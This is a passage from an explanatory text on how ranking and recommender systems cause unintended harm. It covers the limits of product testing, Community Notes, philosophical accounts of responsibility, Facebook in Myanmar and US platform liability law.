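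They also tried dividing an ad's budget instead of adjusting bids out of sight. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and it cost advertisers less. The loss of audience therefore came from how Meta chose to meet the settlement's terms, and a different design could have avoided it.

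## Why product tests miss these effects, and what can find them

Online companies usually test a change to a ranking before launching it. Facebook ran three tests of its 2018 formula, and none revealed how political parties would respond. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company splits users at random into two groups, applies the change to one, and compares the groups on chosen metrics, such as clicks or time spent. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

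*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

### What an A/B test can miss

Suppose a platform with 100 million users tests a ranking that favours posts likely to get comments. It gives the new ranking to 1 million users and compares them with another million who keep the old one. After two weeks, users with the new ranking are writing 5% more comments, so the company launches it for everyone. The test could have missed several kinds of harm.

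Some effects spill over to the comparison group. Suppose the new ranking makes people write 10% more hostile comments, which users in both groups read. If 1% of users have the new ranking, the platform's total of hostile comments rises by only 0.1%. Both groups see the same small rise, so the measured difference in exposure is zero, even though everyone will see 10% more hostile comments after launch.

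The groups can also affect each other through the software. If the company trains both rankings on the same data, the old ranking learns from people using the new one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

Publishers have little reason to adapt until after the launch. Suppose angrier headlines would gain a publisher 20% more views from users with the new ranking and lose it 5% from everyone else. During the test, switching to angrier headlines would change its total views by

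0.01 × 20% − 0.99 × 5% = −4.75%.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines the error in a product test as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of a full launch. At the gaming platform Roblox, where Zheng and Zhao work, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant benefit, but results improved after launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, so the size of the error is unclear. A test could miss a harm in the same way that these tests missed a benefit.

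An average can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose a new ranking lowers the well-being of one user in 10,000 by 40 points on a 100-point scale. In a test group of a million, that is 100 people, and the group's average falls by only 0.004 points. If the standard deviation of the scores is 20 points, chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by about 0.03 points, seven times as much. After launch to 100 million users, the ranking harms 10,000 people. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms showed users at risk of eating disorders more content about extreme dieting, which is a real case where this problem could matter.

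Harm can also take longer to develop than the test lasts. Sigerson and colleagues report that short and long tests usually agree on whether an effect is positive or negative. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results supported the same launch decision 95% of the time. But the exceptions often involve the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. The evidence that short and long tests agree also mostly concerns business metrics, so it doesn't establish that a two-week test can predict effects on well-being or politics.

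An A/B test also measures only the metrics that somebody chose. If nobody at the platform thought to count hostile comments, even an otherwise sound experiment would not have revealed the increase. This is another example of the unanticipated requirements that Rushby describes.

### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that people assigned to the campaign used the app more at night, and that the increase lasted for at least eight weeks after the campaign ended.

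The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to the reminder videos' scores in these users' feeds:

score = f(user, video, context) + b,

where *f* is the normal ranking score and *b* is the bonus. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it stopped once the user had received one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed a tiny part of the feed.

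Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group.

| Outcome | Campaign group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m., campaign week | +14.75% |
| Total app use, campaign week | +2.18% |
| Time playing videos, campaign week | +2.71% |
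| Time watching live streams, campaign week | No significant difference |
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m., eight weeks later | +3.60% |

These averages include everyone in the campaign group, whether or not they received a reminder. For users who received a reminder because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that night-time use rose by about 93%. Total app use in the campaign group stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, then returned to about the control group's level.

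Luo and colleagues think that the recommender system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and that exposure bias had left it with little data to correct the mistake. The campaign showed these users a celebrity video, and the system learned from their responses and changed its later recommendations.

The feeds changed in a lasting way. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group's feeds, the share of anime videos was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that celebrity fans had often seen before the experiment tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the bonus did not affect, stayed the same, so the changes probably didn't come just from people liking the whole app more.

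This is good evidence that the system's recommendations changed, but weaker evidence about why. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% over those eight weeks, much less than the share of gaming videos. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix. Luo and colleagues found the largest increases in celebrity recommendations among users who had previously seen a moderate number of such videos, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

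A one-week A/B test would have caught the immediate rise in night-time use, because the platform was checking for a fall, but it would not have shown how long the rise lasted. In an ordinary product test, a 2% increase in total use would probably have counted as a success. The true effect may also be larger than measured, since the campaign group's behaviour could have influenced the control group's recommendations.

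### Longer tests and separate communities

A holdout is a group of users who don't receive a change, or a series of changes, for months or years. It can reveal slow effects and the combined effect of many small changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook holdout whose ranking had fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, these users were more active than others, and the feed had shown them about 0.4% more posts, so a one-month test would have suggested that the safeguards were bad for business. After two years, these users were less active than others.

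Holdouts still miss effects that reach everybody. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with MSI and a six-month holdout group without it. But any angrier posts that publishers and politicians wrote because of MSI would have reached both groups.

A holdout drawn from existing users may also leave earlier effects in place, as the experiment on switching off X's algorithm suggested. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) compares this to long-time users of the language-learning app Duolingo, who would keep most of what they had learned if they stopped for a week.

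*Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) proposes a "universal holdout", a group of users who don't receive thousands of product changes. Every six or twelve months, companies would compare this group with other users, measuring harm as well as their usual metrics.

To measure spillovers, a company can randomise whole communities whose members mostly interact with each other. On a video platform, it can assign creators and viewers to the same group and show those viewers only videos by those creators. If the creators adapt to a new ranking, the effects stay within their group. The test would still have to run long enough for creators to notice the change.

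Separating people can itself reduce the time they spend on some content. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. They gave every group the same ranking, so any difference came from the separation. They studied new content from creators whom viewers did not already follow or know. When viewers could see such content from only 10% of creators instead of 70%, they spent 12.3% less time on it. The effect on the whole feed was about ten times smaller.

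A bigger platform doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In one version of Shen and colleagues' model, where a few videos suit a viewer far better than the rest, the loss is approximately

1 − p^(1/α),

where *p* is the share of creators who remain and α is higher when exceptional matches are rarer. If p = 0.1 and α = 10, viewers lose about 21% of the value of their best match, however many videos the platform has. But ignoring spillovers can be worse. Shen and colleagues cite work at LinkedIn which found that competition for a shared budget could distort a result by up to 230% of the true effect.

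### Surveys, outside audits and simulation

Surveys can detect experiences that software misses. A program may classify a message as harmless when it is threatening because of who sent it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a regular Meta survey that asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020, a comparison with a holdout group found that recent Instagram changes had made reported bullying less severe but no less common.

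Specific survey questions detect these effects better than broad ones. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not measurably change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Analysing vulnerable groups separately can also help, since a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

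Outsiders can audit a system without the company's cooperation. Simulated accounts, like those in the TikTok and YouTube audits, can show what it recommends to viewers with a particular history, but not how people feel about the recommendations. In data donation, real users share records of what they saw. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to record 196 million items that consenting users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The extension worked only on computers, so it didn't record what people saw on their phones.

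Simulation lets engineers try out failures and attacks that would be harmful to test on real users. For example, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's fact-checking system by feeding simulated ratings into its public code. X had already launched the system, but a company could run the same kind of test before launch. The results depend on how realistic the simulated users are, which was also the main weakness of the simulated social networks discussed earlier.

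### Ranking by agreement

Another approach is to change what the system rewards. Ranking by engagement can promote a post because half its readers love it and the other half hate it. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets X users write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

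The system predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is the leniency of rater *u*, and i(n) is the helpfulness of note *n*. The software uses past ratings to estimate f(u) and f(n), the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The predicted rating is higher when f(u) and f(n) have the same sign. According to Truong and colleagues, the basic rule is to publish a note if i(n) is above 0.4 and f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5.

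Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, so i(u) is 0, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 give a note 1, and ten at −1 give it 0. Its average rating is 0.9, but the equations are

0.2 + i(n) + f(n) = 1

0.2 + i(n) − f(n) = 0,

so i(n) is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. Another note averages 0.8 on both sides. Its f(n) is 0 and its i(n) is 0.6, so X publishes it despite its lower average.

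The real calculation also penalises large values, so that a few ratings don't affect the scores too much. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The software therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and gives a note a high helpfulness score only if viewpoints don't explain its ratings.

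Published notes seem to reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of other posts that had spread similarly before the note appeared. After the note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Many people had already seen the post before then, so the reductions over its whole life were 11.6% and 5.5%. An A/B test could not easily have measured these totals, because when one user doesn't repost a post, followers in both the test and control groups may never see it.

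Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed only 10% of 437,396 Community Notes, and that 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared. Once a note was public, raters tended to support it if they shared its author's viewpoint and vote it down if they held an opposing one. Displaying a note therefore changed the ratings that X used to decide whether to display it. Notes on posts about health or politics were especially likely to disappear.

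Truong and colleagues' simulation suggests that a small group could also suppress notes deliberately. When about 12% of simulated raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of those notes appeared. The system tries to remove raters who often disagree with the final decision, but enough hostile raters shift that decision towards their own ratings. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate.

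X has considered ranking ordinary posts by whether people with different perspectives like them. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes a pilot in which some Community Notes contributors rated posts to help X identify those with this kind of appeal. According to Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help the company highlight such posts.

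Stray and colleagues tested related ideas in real feeds around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one result this weak could be due to chance, but the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction.

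The evidence for ranking by agreement is weaker. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, and people spent less time on X. Two other alternatives significantly reduced polarisation. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from a range of reliable sources, though it also made users' reported experiences slightly worse. Because the language model only predicted agreement, the experiment did not test a feed that used real ratings, as Community Notes does.

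Rewarding agreement could also cause harm. A true claim may score badly because one side dislikes it, and a minority's complaint may get little support from either side. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that bridging does not correct bias by omission. If nobody writes a note about a false post, there is nothing to rate. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that small language communities may not have enough raters on both sides for any note to qualify. The single scale of viewpoints can also miss other disagreements, such as those between generations.

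Publishers would probably adapt to this ranking too. If a feed rewarded approval from both parties, publishers could get that approval more easily with inoffensive posts about pets than with careful reporting on immigration.

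## Who is responsible when no one intended the harm

Even careful testing will miss some harms, and people will then ask who is to blame. Responsibility here means being open to moral blame, accountability means having to answer for an outcome, and liability means owing a legal remedy. A party can have one of these without another. For example, an insurance company pays for a car crash without anyone blaming it.

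### The usual conditions for blame

*Computing and Accountability* (1994) by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), gives two conditions for blaming someone for a harm: the person's actions or omissions must have helped to cause it, and the person must have been at fault. Fault includes recklessness and negligence as well as intent, so ignorance is not always an excuse. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person could and should have found out. Robert Morris released the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that did widespread damage because of a bug in his code. He did not intend the damage, but few people thought that this cleared him.

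The causal condition is hard to apply to large systems because a harm may not depend on any one contribution. Suppose a server fails when its load exceeds 100 units, and 12 teams each add a feature that uses 10. The load reaches 120 and the server fails, but it would also have failed at 110 with any one feature removed. Each team can truthfully say that its feature made no difference, although the features together caused the failure. Nissenbaum avoids this problem by treating the condition as met by anyone whose action was a significant factor among others, but that leaves open how large a factor has to be.

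The fault condition is also harder to apply when each person knows only a small part of the system. Gotterbarn (2001) describes a major US telephone outage in 1991. Engineers had changed three lines in a program of several million and did not test the change because it seemed insignificant. Most three-line changes do no harm, so skipping the test can become a habit.

In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart separates two difficulties that often occur together. In the problem of many hands, so many people contributed that no one person's part seems to account for the harm. In the problem of many causes, the harm came from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. One programmer could write both pieces of code that together cause a retry storm, which would have many causes but only one contributor. A social-media feed usually has both problems.

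### Nissenbaum's four barriers

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) expands on four barriers to accountability in computing that Nissenbaum had described earlier. She illustrates one of them, the problem of many hands, with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known incidents, three of them fatal. The causes included at least two serious programming errors, a faulty switch, obscure error messages and inadequate testing. The designers had reused code from earlier models, whose hardware safety devices had kept the code's faults from doing harm, but left equivalent devices out of the new machine.

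Designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the injuries caused by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The technicians who pressed the buttons were closest to the injuries, but not necessarily the most to blame. Nissenbaum argues that blame is hard to trace in such cases, but that someone may still deserve it. For instance, after a patient sued in 1985, the manufacturer made no special effort to tell other clinics that used the machine.

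Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Large programs do always contain some, but someone may still be to blame for a particular bug. Nissenbaum compares two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because of a defective design, although its builders had followed the best specifications of the day. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite knowing the limitations of its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Someone who treats every bug as a natural hazard will miss the cases where, as with Challenger, people knew about the problem beforehand.

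People also blame the computer, as when a bank clerk says that "the computer" made a mistake. Computers are convenient scapegoats because they perform tasks that people used to answer for. A bank can ask a loan adviser why they approved a bad loan. If the bank replaces the adviser with a program and does not decide who will answer for the program's loans, nobody has that duty any more.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights while refusing responsibility for defects. In a licence that Nissenbaum quotes, Apple sold software "as is" and denied liability for damage even if someone had warned it that the damage might occur. She contrasts this with the owner of a dog, who is responsible if it escapes and bites someone.

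### The barriers in machine learning

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds all four barriers to accountability in machine learning. Different groups may choose the task and the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use. Many teams also start with a model that another company trained, so a system already built by many hands becomes one component of a larger one.

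Machine learning also makes it easier to excuse errors as inevitable. Suppose a model detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised. If it misses one patient's tumour, they can say they expected some errors. If it does much worse than 94%, they can call the drop a bug. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers can switch between these excuses. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough and can explain that decision, even if nobody can explain the individual error.

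Developers can also use chance as an excuse for harm. Training the same model on the same tumour images in a different order can change how well it performs, so they may blame a missed tumour on randomness. Companies also use trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out, and some blame users for accidents. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and crashes involving its Autopilot driving feature.

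The barriers to assigning responsibility for unintended harm may not be permanent. Many researchers have developed training methods to reduce discrimination by machine-learning models, rather than dismissing it as the unavoidable result of biased data. Whether an error counts as inevitable therefore depends partly on how hard people have tried to prevent it.

### The responsibility gap

These barriers make responsible people hard to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the stronger claim that for some harms, there is nobody to find. His argument starts from a principle about control and adds five claims about learning machines:

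1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. As engineers move from writing every instruction to training neural networks and evolving programs automatically, they become less able to inspect what a machine has learned.
3. A machine that learns while in use gets some of its behaviour from its surroundings, which its designers do not control.
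4. Learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable.
5. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines are too fast or have better information, or because supervision would cost too much.
6. Society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, programmer or operator for some of what learning machines do. In one of his examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office building leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation.

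Feeds fit much of this description. They learn from what users do, and nobody could check each ranking before a user sees it. The sixth claim fits them less well. Facebook and X have both run chronological feeds, so a company that uses a learned ranking is choosing it over something simpler. Engineers also keep much control over a learned ranking. For example, people at Facebook chose how many points a comment earned under the MSI formula.

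### Answering for the risk of deployment

One reply to Matthias is that designers can be held responsible for releasing a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. They may not control each action, but they decide whether to release the system, what limits to set and how closely to monitor it. The lift manufacturer could have added a rule that no passenger waits more than five minutes without predicting which passenger would otherwise be stranded.

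Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning, but says there may have been no safer system to sell. He also writes that knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors.

Not knowing who will be harmed does not seem to excuse engineers, since people often deserve blame for creating a risk even when they could not know whom it would harm, as drunk drivers do. Suppose a feed has 100 million users, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm in a year. The expected number of victims is 100, and the chance that there are none is about e^(−100), which is practically zero. If the engineers know the rate, they have accepted the harm in the sense that matters for blame.

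The reply is weaker when nobody could have anticipated even the type of harm. The designers are then responsible only if they neglected general precautions, such as watching for trouble and keeping a way to turn the system off. If they took those precautions, a responsibility gap remains, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described. He had already noted that society spreads the cost of ordinary accidents without fault through taxation and insurance. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution to the responsibility gap, and that it was widening.

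### Can an organisation be to blame when no member is?

Some philosophers think that a company can be responsible for a harm even if none of its employees is. Voting gives one reason to take this view seriously. Suppose a company's policy is to delay a product if harm is likely and would be severe. Three managers consider a launch.

| | Is harm likely? | Would it be serious? | Delay the launch? |
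|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager applies the policy consistently. But if they vote only on whether to delay, they launch the product even though most of them think it is likely to do harm and most think any harm would be serious. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The mistake is in the procedure, and the company could fix it by having managers vote separately on whether harm is likely and whether it would be serious.

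A company can also gather facts that its employees hold separately. In the earlier example, the engineer, the designer and the support worker each know part of the problem with an app. If a company never arranges to gather such facts, it seems fair to blame it for its ignorance, even if every employee did a reasonable job.

The people who chose a company's procedures are often to blame for the harm, and an investigator should look for them. But a procedure may have grown out of dozens of small decisions by people who have since left, while the company still exists and can change it. Blaming "the company" could, however, become another way to excuse everyone in it. Nissenbaum guards against this by separating accountability from compensation. People who are jointly responsible for a harm can split the compensation, but she thinks each of them has to answer for the harm in full. Gotterbarn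 adds that people can be responsible to different degrees. The two views are compatible if everyone involved owes an honest account, and those who knew more or had more power deserve more of the blame.

### Answering without being at fault

People can also take on a duty to answer for something that was not their fault, as parents do when their children break a neighbour's window. Some philosophers have suggested that a person could agree to take the blame for an autonomous machine, either beforehand or afterwards.

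An agreement to answer for a feed's harms can create a duty to explain and repair them, but it probably cannot make anyone deserve blame. An executive who volunteers for this role has done nothing wrong by volunteering. A company could abuse the arrangement by giving the duty to a junior employee with no power over the system. It makes more sense to give the duty to someone who can get information about the system, change it and turn it off.

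*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from the rules an organisation uses to reward or punish conduct. It argues that organisations often have good moral reasons to adopt such rules, because they offer benefits ordinary blame cannot. A company can therefore decide who must explain a harmful ranking before anyone has settled who, if anyone, was at fault.

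Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes accountability as a social practice in which an actor, such as a person or company, owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a group of customers. The forum questions the actor, judges the explanation and may impose a penalty. Johnson takes most of this from the political scientist Mark Bovens, but she disagrees with the implication that both sides must already accept that an explanation is due. A factory that refuses to tell local residents what it releases into their water may still owe them an explanation. Their demand may help create an expectation that factories explain such releases, which a legislature could later make law.

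Johnson offers a way to close part of the responsibility gap without first deciding whether an algorithm's designers could have predicted its behaviour. But she defines a forum very broadly, as any group whose members believe an actor owes them an explanation, and some groups make unreasonable demands. Forums also differ greatly in power. A regulator can fine a company, while people in a poor country may have no way to make it respond.

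### Warnings about Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In *Meta's Toxic Algorithm 'Substantially Contributed' to Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar*, Cameron and DeGeurin cite an estimate of more than 25,000 deaths. Before the campaign began, people were already using Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and local groups had been complaining to the company about it for years.

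Much of the evidence about those complaints comes from BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned and paid for. BSR, a non-profit organisation, consulted about 60 people on two visits to Myanmar and interviewed Facebook employees. According to the report, civil-society organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. One interviewee spoke of "four years of calls for action" and said Facebook took real action only after a letter from these organisations received attention. Others said they had reported so many posts that they seemed to be doing Facebook's work for it.

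Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar by mid-2018, and people there often said that "Facebook is the internet", but the company had no staff or office in the country. BSR found that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, and that posts had been linked to violence offline. It also found that Facebook had greatly expanded free expression in Myanmar. BSR warned against overestimating the company's link to human rights violations, because the state had the main duty to prevent them.

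Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, wrote in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that BSR had concluded "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and that Facebook agreed it should do more. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's assessment "anodyne" and argued that news outlets had reported it as an admission of guilt partly because of Warofka's note. BSR said it had relied on information from Facebook and others and had not examined all the company's data. The assessment is therefore good evidence that people warned Facebook, but it could not measure how much the feed had contributed to the violence.

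Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) says that Meta contributed substantially to the atrocities against the Rohingya. It says that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" content that incited violence, and that the company "knew or should have known" that they were spreading harmful content about the Rohingya. That wording covers both knowledge and culpable ignorance.

Much of the disagreement concerns whether Facebook only hosted this content or also promoted it. BSR used the UN's guidelines for business, under which a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through its products. A company that contributes must stop doing so, while one that is only linked has more discretion over how to respond. BSR gives hate speech on a platform as an example of a harm that internet companies may only be linked to. But if a company's ranking system shows a hateful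 post to thousands of people who would not otherwise have seen it, the company has helped spread it.

Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) formula cannot have contributed to the start of the campaign in Myanmar, because Facebook launched it about five months later. The feed already used likes, comments and shares, so it could plausibly have amplified posts before then. It is harder to say how much this amplification affected the violence. The UN's fact-finding mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence, and Amnesty International presented its report as a response to that call. An analysis of what Meta knew and did can support a judgement about fault, but nobody can observe what would have happened with a different feed.

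### When an unforeseen harm becomes a neglected one

An organisation neglects a harm when it has credible reports of that type of harm and could reasonably act on them, but lets too much time pass without doing so. This is true even if it did not predict the particular event. The more serious the possible harm, the less evidence the organisation should need before it investigates. It should promptly investigate even a few credible warnings about ethnic violence, though it could leave a few complaints about a button's appearance until later.

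By this test, Facebook had neglected hate speech in Myanmar well before August 2017. Civil-society groups had raised concerns for about five years, and some of the remedies were not technically difficult. Facebook reported that it had 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing posts in August 2018 and 99 by early November, so it could recruit reviewers fairly quickly once it made this a priority. In August 2018, it also banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the armed forces.

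Some of the delay was more excusable. Warofka explained that most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in a way that did not follow the international standard for encoding text, which made automatic detection harder, though it did not prevent human review. Facebook's automatic detection later improved. The share of hate speech that the company found before anyone reported it rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. These figures cover only posts that Facebook acted on, so they do not show how many it missed.

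The case is less clear for the ranking. The early warnings that BSR describes were mainly about hateful posts and false information, not about how the feed chose what to promote. In 2018, BSR was still recommending that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar. Facebook might therefore have been sincere if it said it did not know what effects its ranking had. But only Facebook had the data to find out, and the warnings gave it a strong reason to look. An organisation is to blame for this kind of ignorance, at least once it has had a reasonable time to investigate.

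Johnson's account helps to explain why the warnings had so little effect. Local groups acted as a forum by demanding answers, but they could not penalise Facebook. One person told BSR that the company cared more about its reputation in the US Congress than about solutions in Myanmar. Some accountability followed. Facebook published the assessment, and by August 2020 it had begun to give UN investigators data it had preserved. In 2022, however, Amnesty International found that Meta had only partly acknowledged its role and had not provided an effective remedy to Rohingya communities.

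### What an individual engineer owes

Nobody can reasonably expect an engineer who adjusts one signal in a feed to predict ethnic violence, but engineers are responsible for more than meeting a specification. Gotterbarn describes a programmer who wrote software that raised and lowered an X-ray device on a pole, as specified. One day a technician told a patient to get off the table, then lowered the device to table height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed them to death. If the programmer had thought about how people would use the device, the software might have asked for confirmation before moving that low.

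Gotterbarn calls the missing attitude "positive responsibility", meaning a concern for how one's work affects other people. Unlike blame, it applies before anything goes wrong, and several people can have it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly describes it as identifying and fulfilling the duties that come with a role.

In a large company, an engineer's duties probably include asking who could be hurt, testing for the likeliest problems, and reporting concerns to someone with the power to act. The Facebook employee who asked in 2017 whether extra points for emoji reactions would favour controversial posts met at least part of these duties. Once an engineer has raised a well-founded concern, more of the responsibility falls on the managers who can change the system. If they ignore it and the harm is serious, the engineer may have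 to go further, for example by refusing to do the work or telling a regulator. How much further depends on the strength of the evidence, the severity of the harm and what the engineer stands to lose.

Companies and professional bodies can make this easier. Nissenbaum recommended a standard of care for software that would include simpler designs, independent audits and good documentation. Such a standard would help investigators tell negligent errors from unavoidable ones. It would also give engineers something to cite besides their own misgivings when a manager wants to skip a test.

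## How courts and regulators assign liability for ranking systems

Courts can make a company pay for a harm that nobody intended without settling every moral question about blame. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety. Neither case was about whether the companies should have removed particular posts, because a US law usually prevents people from suing a platform over what its users write. The same law limited what the courts could do about ranking.

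### The main legal routes

A company is negligent if it harms people by failing to take the reasonable care it owed them. The usual test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company in its position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Harm that the company foresaw and accepted meets this test, as does harm that it should have foreseen, but harm that no reasonable effort would have revealed does not.

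Someone can also sue over a defective design, as they might over a car with a weak fuel tank. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* gives California's two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Strict product liability does not require the injured person to prove that the maker was careless, so it can cover some harms that negligence cannot.

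A third route to liability is failure to warn. A company that knows or should know about a danger users would not notice may have to warn them, even if the design was reasonable.

State governments can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public. Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, points out that New Mexico's attorney general therefore did not have to prove that Meta's design had harmed any particular child. A second option is to sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Courts normally order the defendant to "abate" the nuisance, meaning to stop it and clean it up.

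All of these routes except consumer protection usually require proof that the company helped cause the harm. Courts often ask whether its conduct was a "substantial factor", which need not be the only or main cause. This makes it easier to hold one company liable when several contributed.

### Why plaintiffs sue over design and not over posts

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained the law's background in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Earlier courts had held services that removed some offensive posts liable for others they missed. This gave services a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress wanted to remove that incentive.

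To decide whether Section 230 bars a claim, courts look at what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. If the company would have had to monitor other people's posts, Section 230 bars it.

Suppose an app sends a 14-year-old a notification at 2 a.m., she opens it, and the feed shows her a video promoting extreme dieting. She could not sue the company for failing to remove the video. She might be able to sue over the notification, because the company could stop sending notifications at night without reviewing any posts. A claim that the feed should not have recommended the video is harder to classify, because the company itself makes the recommendation but someone else made the video.

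In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed, together with the app's reward system, had encouraged dangerous driving. The claim did not depend on anyone's post, because the alleged danger came from a tool Snapchat had built.

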